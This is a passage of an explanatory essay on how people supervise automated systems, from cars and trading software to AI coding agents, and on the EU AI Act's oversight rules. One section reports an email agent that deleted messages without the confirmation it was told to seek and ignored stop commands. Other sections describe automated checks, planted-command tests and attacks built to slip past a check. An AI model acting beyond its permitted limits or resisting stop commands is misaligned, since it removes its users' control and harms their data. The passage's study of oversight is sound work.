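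In 2004, Kaber and Endsley used their box-elimination task again, varying the level of automation and how long it stayed on before the student had to work by hand. The level largely determined how well students did the main task and how aware they were of it. The time automation stayed on mostly affected their workload and how well they watched a separate gauge, which they did better when it was on for longer. Handing a task back therefore takes attention from something else, which could be the more important job in a busy control room.

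Each time a car hands control back to its driver, it also creates a risk. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) compared drivers who got control back at regular intervals with drivers who got it back because they had been looking away from the road. The drivers on the regular schedule looked ahead more consistently and steered more steadily afterwards, but both groups needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A driver who got control back every ten minutes would spend about 7 per cent of the journey settling.

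Waiting for signs of inattention before returning control is also a problem, because an inattentive operator may need the practice most but is the least ready to start. Asking a distracted person to watch some gauges does little harm, but asking them to take over a moving car might. Merat and colleagues doubted that regular handovers were a practical way to keep drivers involved. The method suits work in which the task can be handed over at a quiet moment and a clumsy start does little harm.

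### Letting the machine stop

If people cannot be relied on to take over quickly, designers can try to make a quick takeover unnecessary. Bainbridge thought the automation should shut a process down where stopping it is simple and cheap. Railways have long worked this way. A train brakes to a halt if it loses its signal or its driver is incapacitated, and the signalling keeps other trains away from it.

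Roads have no such protection. When a Level 3 driver ignores a takeover request, the car may stop in a traffic lane, where its safety depends on the drivers behind it. In both of the BlueCruise crashes in early 2024, a car using the system hit a stationary car on a motorway.

Two more recent deaths involved stationary cars that had automation of their own. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes how the website Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US road safety regulator:

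| | Seminole County, Florida | Mesa, Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 October 2025, about 9.25 pm | 31 October 2025, just after 3 am |
| Where the car stood | Centre lane of Interstate 4 | Loop 202 motorway |
| What hit it | A lorry, which pushed it into a second lorry | A Ford F-350 pickup, across the whole rear |

Both cars were 2020 Model 3s, and both drivers died. According to the reports, each car had a driver assistance system on and was travelling at 0 mph. Citing confidential business information, Tesla had blacked out the description of each crash, the software version and whether the car was within the system's intended operating area.

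Without those details, nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell why the cars stopped. A driver who fell ill or asleep may have failed to respond to the warnings until the system stopped the car, as Ford's system also does. The software may have braked for a nonexistent obstacle, or the driver may have stopped the car. These explanations call for different remedies. If the system stopped because the driver was unresponsive, the fallback worked as designed, and the design is at fault because it left a helpless person in fast traffic. If the car braked for an obstacle that was not there, its perception is at fault, and an alert driver could have pressed the accelerator.

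We also can't tell from two crashes whether stopping is more dangerous than continuing to drive. A car that keeps going with an unconscious driver may kill someone too, and a stop that ends without a collision rarely makes the news. To compare the two, regulators would need to know how often cars stop in live lanes, why, and for how long. Outsiders have even less information in Europe, where the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 and kept its safety review secret at the company's request.

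Leaving the lane is usually safer than stopping in it, but the car must assess its surroundings correctly when something has already gone wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. It would have been better for the car to stay where it was.

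Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so their equivalent is to land. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, picks an airport, radios its plan to air traffic control, lands and brakes to a halt. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and the system switched itself on. The two pilots were conscious and let it finish the landing. Autoland succeeds where a car's emergency stop may not because it continues until the aircraft is somewhere safe, and because controllers clear other traffic out of the way.

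### Asking a remote worker

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who could take over. When the software in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, can't resolve a situation with confidence, it can send a question to a remote worker, who views the car's camera feeds and answers. The software still controls the car, and makes it wait or stop if necessary. The worker therefore doesn't have to respond quickly, and a short delay normally does no harm.

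A remote worker who has time to answer can still answer wrongly. They join without having followed the situation, and they can see and hear less than a driver in the car could. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to proceed.

Remote staff can be overwhelmed when many vehicles need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built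 up, and some waited in the road for an answer.

A company can run remote help with few staff because its cars seldom need help at the same moment. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. As a simple model, suppose one event affects every car in a fleet of 1,000 that has 20 remote workers. Each car stands still until it gets an answer, and each answer takes half a minute, so the workers can answer a total of 40 requests a minute.

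| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time before a car needs help | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Workers needed to keep up | About 8 | About 48 |
| Cars waiting for an answer | Hardly any | About 580 |
| Average wait | Seconds at most | About 14.5 minutes |

The request rates are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. On an ordinary evening, more than half of the workers have nothing to do. When cars need help six times as often, most of the fleet stops. Each stopped car is doing what its designers intended, and one alone would be a nuisance, but hundreds block the streets, possibly for fire engines and ambulances too. A company that tests its fallback one car at a time will not discover this problem.

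Employing 48 people for an event that happens once in several years would be expensive, and they would have trouble staying ready while they waited. Cars could instead pull into a side street before asking for help, or a company could take its fleet off the road in stages as soon as requests begin to rise. Both would reduce the harm from a long wait without shortening it.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. It said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. It said it would now send the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and it promised to improve its emergency procedures. The change should prevent a similar backlog, but it also raises the degree of automation, so when a car misjudges a dark junction, a person is less likely to have looked at it first.

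## People supervising AI advisers and agents

A Waymo car that needs help stops and waits for an answer, but much other software keeps running until somebody stops it. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its staff took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program. The program followed fixed rules and would not count as AI today, but its supervisors had much the same job as people who now oversee AI systems.

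### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a Knight program that split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The program ran on eight servers. A technician installing new code missed one of them, and nobody checked the work. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

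The eighth server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new code started the old function on that server. Power Peg had originally stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest Power Peg. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

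From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the trading program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not show the limit for each account, so they had to know that this account's limit was $2 million. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the trades were coming from.

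While the program kept trading, the technology team tried to fix it. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was a sensible guess, because the trouble had started on the new code's first day. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and removing the new code allowed incoming orders to start it there. Like the crew of the USS John S. McCain, the team made matters worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

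Knight's staff could have disconnected the program from the market without diagnosing the fault. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this, and no control that stopped trading automatically when the firm exceeded its limits. This was a clear case for the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended. Disconnecting would have cost Knight some business, but the fault was costing it an average of about $10 million a minute.

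### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out, for instance by running commands on a computer. One way to supervise an agent is to require a person's approval before it acts. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long worked this way by default, showing the user each command to accept or reject.

Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure does not by itself show that they are inattentive. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 per cent of them, almost the same as a user who approved every request without reading it. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, so they must read many of those. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does,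 and they may reject one because it is clumsy rather than unsafe.

Anthropic measured attention more directly by planting dangerous commands. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky.

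| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89 per cent. Using both would have helped very little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed (5 per cent). They caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same dangers.

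Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the decline seen in vigilance experiments, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The code was not the testers' own, and people might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated check the default, and its announcement does not say how often the check blocks harmless commands. But even if real users caught three times the testers' 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, they would miss most of them.

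Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users had chosen the method themselves, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the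 user.

Anthropic suggested that experienced users had switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is poor evidence of attention. In 32 per cent of interruptions, the most common type, users supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. To learn that, researchers would have to plant errors in the agent's work and count how many users stopped it.

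### Reviewing what AI has written

Supervisors can also let an agent finish and then check the result. Software companies have long done this with human programmers. A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reviews it, and if the colleague approves, the company adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this process at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI within a year. The study analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

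| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in ten months. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total also grew, roughly nine times as many changes went unreviewed. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

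Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews did no harm, because a revert happens only after several other steps:

share reverted = (share with a defect) × (chance that somebody finds it in time) × (chance that they revert the change rather than patch it)

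Suppose 4 per cent of a company's code changes have a defect, and people find half of these defective changes and revert half of the ones they find. The company reverts 1 per cent of all changes. If the defect rate doubles to 8 per cent but people find only a quarter of the defective changes, because fewer of them are reading the code, the company still reverts 1 per cent.

He and colleagues acknowledged that reverts can miss defects, system failures and code that is hard to maintain. They found no difference in how likely developers were to fix a bug or add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times over the study, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Without the company's records of reported faults, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old problems or new ones.

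Reviewers still gave AI-written code some attention. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. The bigger problem was the number of changes. A reviewer can take as long as they like over any one change, but Bainbridge's point that a person cannot check a faster computer in real time still applies.

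The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed a smaller share of changes that showed traces of AI use than of other changes, and the gap was typically 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 rate on changes with traces of AI use and to 46 per cent on the rest. The fall on the rest suggests that reviewers had less time for all changes, though some of these probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

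Companies can also use AI to help with reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of the developers surveyed used it to understand changes or guide their review. The study found no sign that this removed the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI because they already have too much to review. If so, those who use it would look overloaded even if it helped them.

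### When an AI adviser is wrong

Doctors can follow wrong AI advice on a diagnosis, even though they have years of training for the task and fewer answers to check than a software reviewer does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

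Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other half. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered recommendations, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

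The doctors clearly showed automation bias, even though they had recently learned to watch for it. However, both groups had AI, so the trial does not show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had tested that with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce the harm.

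On these figures, a hospital that could not tell whether its model was biased would gain from using it only if the chance of bias was below about one in five. Both experiments used written cases, so the clinicians could not order another test or ask a colleague, and no patient would suffer from a mistake. The results are probably better evidence of how people use advice than of how many patients it would harm.

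### Stopping an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. She wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

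The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that her repeated commands to stop failed. A screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent afterwards, "I couldn't get you to stop until I killed all the processes". The evidence comes from her own posts and screenshots, and accounts differ on how much email she lost.

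According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when it shortened the record of its work to fit the amount of text it can handle at once. This had not happened when she first tried the agent on a small test inbox, and she called moving to her real inbox a "rookie mistake". Like Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, her trial left out the condition that caused the failure. The agent later produced an apology for violating her instruction, but a language model's apology is not evidence of what caused its behaviour.

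Yue's phone commands were messages to the agent, so they could work only if the agent read and followed them. Ending its processes on the computer did not depend on the agent. Anyone who runs an agent should therefore have a way to stop it without its cooperation, and should know before they start how to use that method from wherever they will be.

AI companies are building such controls for their own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that stops them, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also halts if the control system itself breaks down, so the system works more like a train that brakes when it loses its signal than like a command sent to the agent.

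The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said in August 2026 that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. If they used all of that time, the decision would take about 50 times as long as the halt. The rule is a clear improvement on Knight's approach, because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of further attempts at repair. Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on the software. Knight's program, at its average rate, would have made another 52,000 trades in 35 seconds.

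### What software supervisors can do that drivers cannot

Someone supervising software can often pause it, spend an hour working out what it has done, and let it continue from the same point, whereas a driver who takes over at 130 km/h has to steer at once. The research on takeover times is therefore of little relevance to most of this work. The findings on attention, understanding, reliance and skill loss are more relevant.

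Supervisors can also undo many mistakes. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, and an email program can hold deleted messages for a month. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But somebody has to notice a mistake and know which change to undo, and Knight's staff made their losses worse by undoing the wrong one.

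A second program can check the first without fatigue. Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session lasted. But even after Anthropic had strengthened it, the check missed 7 per cent of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it.

Adding a check also changes the job of anyone who reviews what it lets through. If it blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands, the reviewer sees about a ninth as many as before, and people are more likely to miss signals that are rarer. Reviewers may use their time better by reviewing only the few actions that could do serious and lasting harm. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

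### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Article 14 requires the company that provides such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

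- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two people checking separately may do better than Skitka's pairs, who worked together, as long as the second person does not simply trust the first.

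None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an EU amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Even then, Article 14 will not normally cover a general coding agent or email assistant, because neither is high-risk in itself.

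### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies and compared what the policies expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. Green concluded that the policies wrongly assume people can perform the oversight they require.

Green also thought such rules could do harm. A government agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and when the algorithm fails, that person takes the blame. This is close to Elish's argument about moral crumple zones. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

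The best reply is that how well people can oversee a system depends on how their job is designed. In the aircraft icing experiment, for example, a more informative display helped pilots recover from the aid's mistakes. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, so it does not rely on just any person being able to do the job. The Act also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, robustness and risk management, so the overseer is not meant to be the only safeguard.

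This reply answers the claim that human oversight cannot work, but it does not provide the evidence Green demands that oversight does work. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider might try to comply by supplying a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, although the doctors in Qazi's study followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. Regulators could ask providers to plant known errors in realistic work and report how many the overseers find. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which also gives screeners regular practice at finding weapons.
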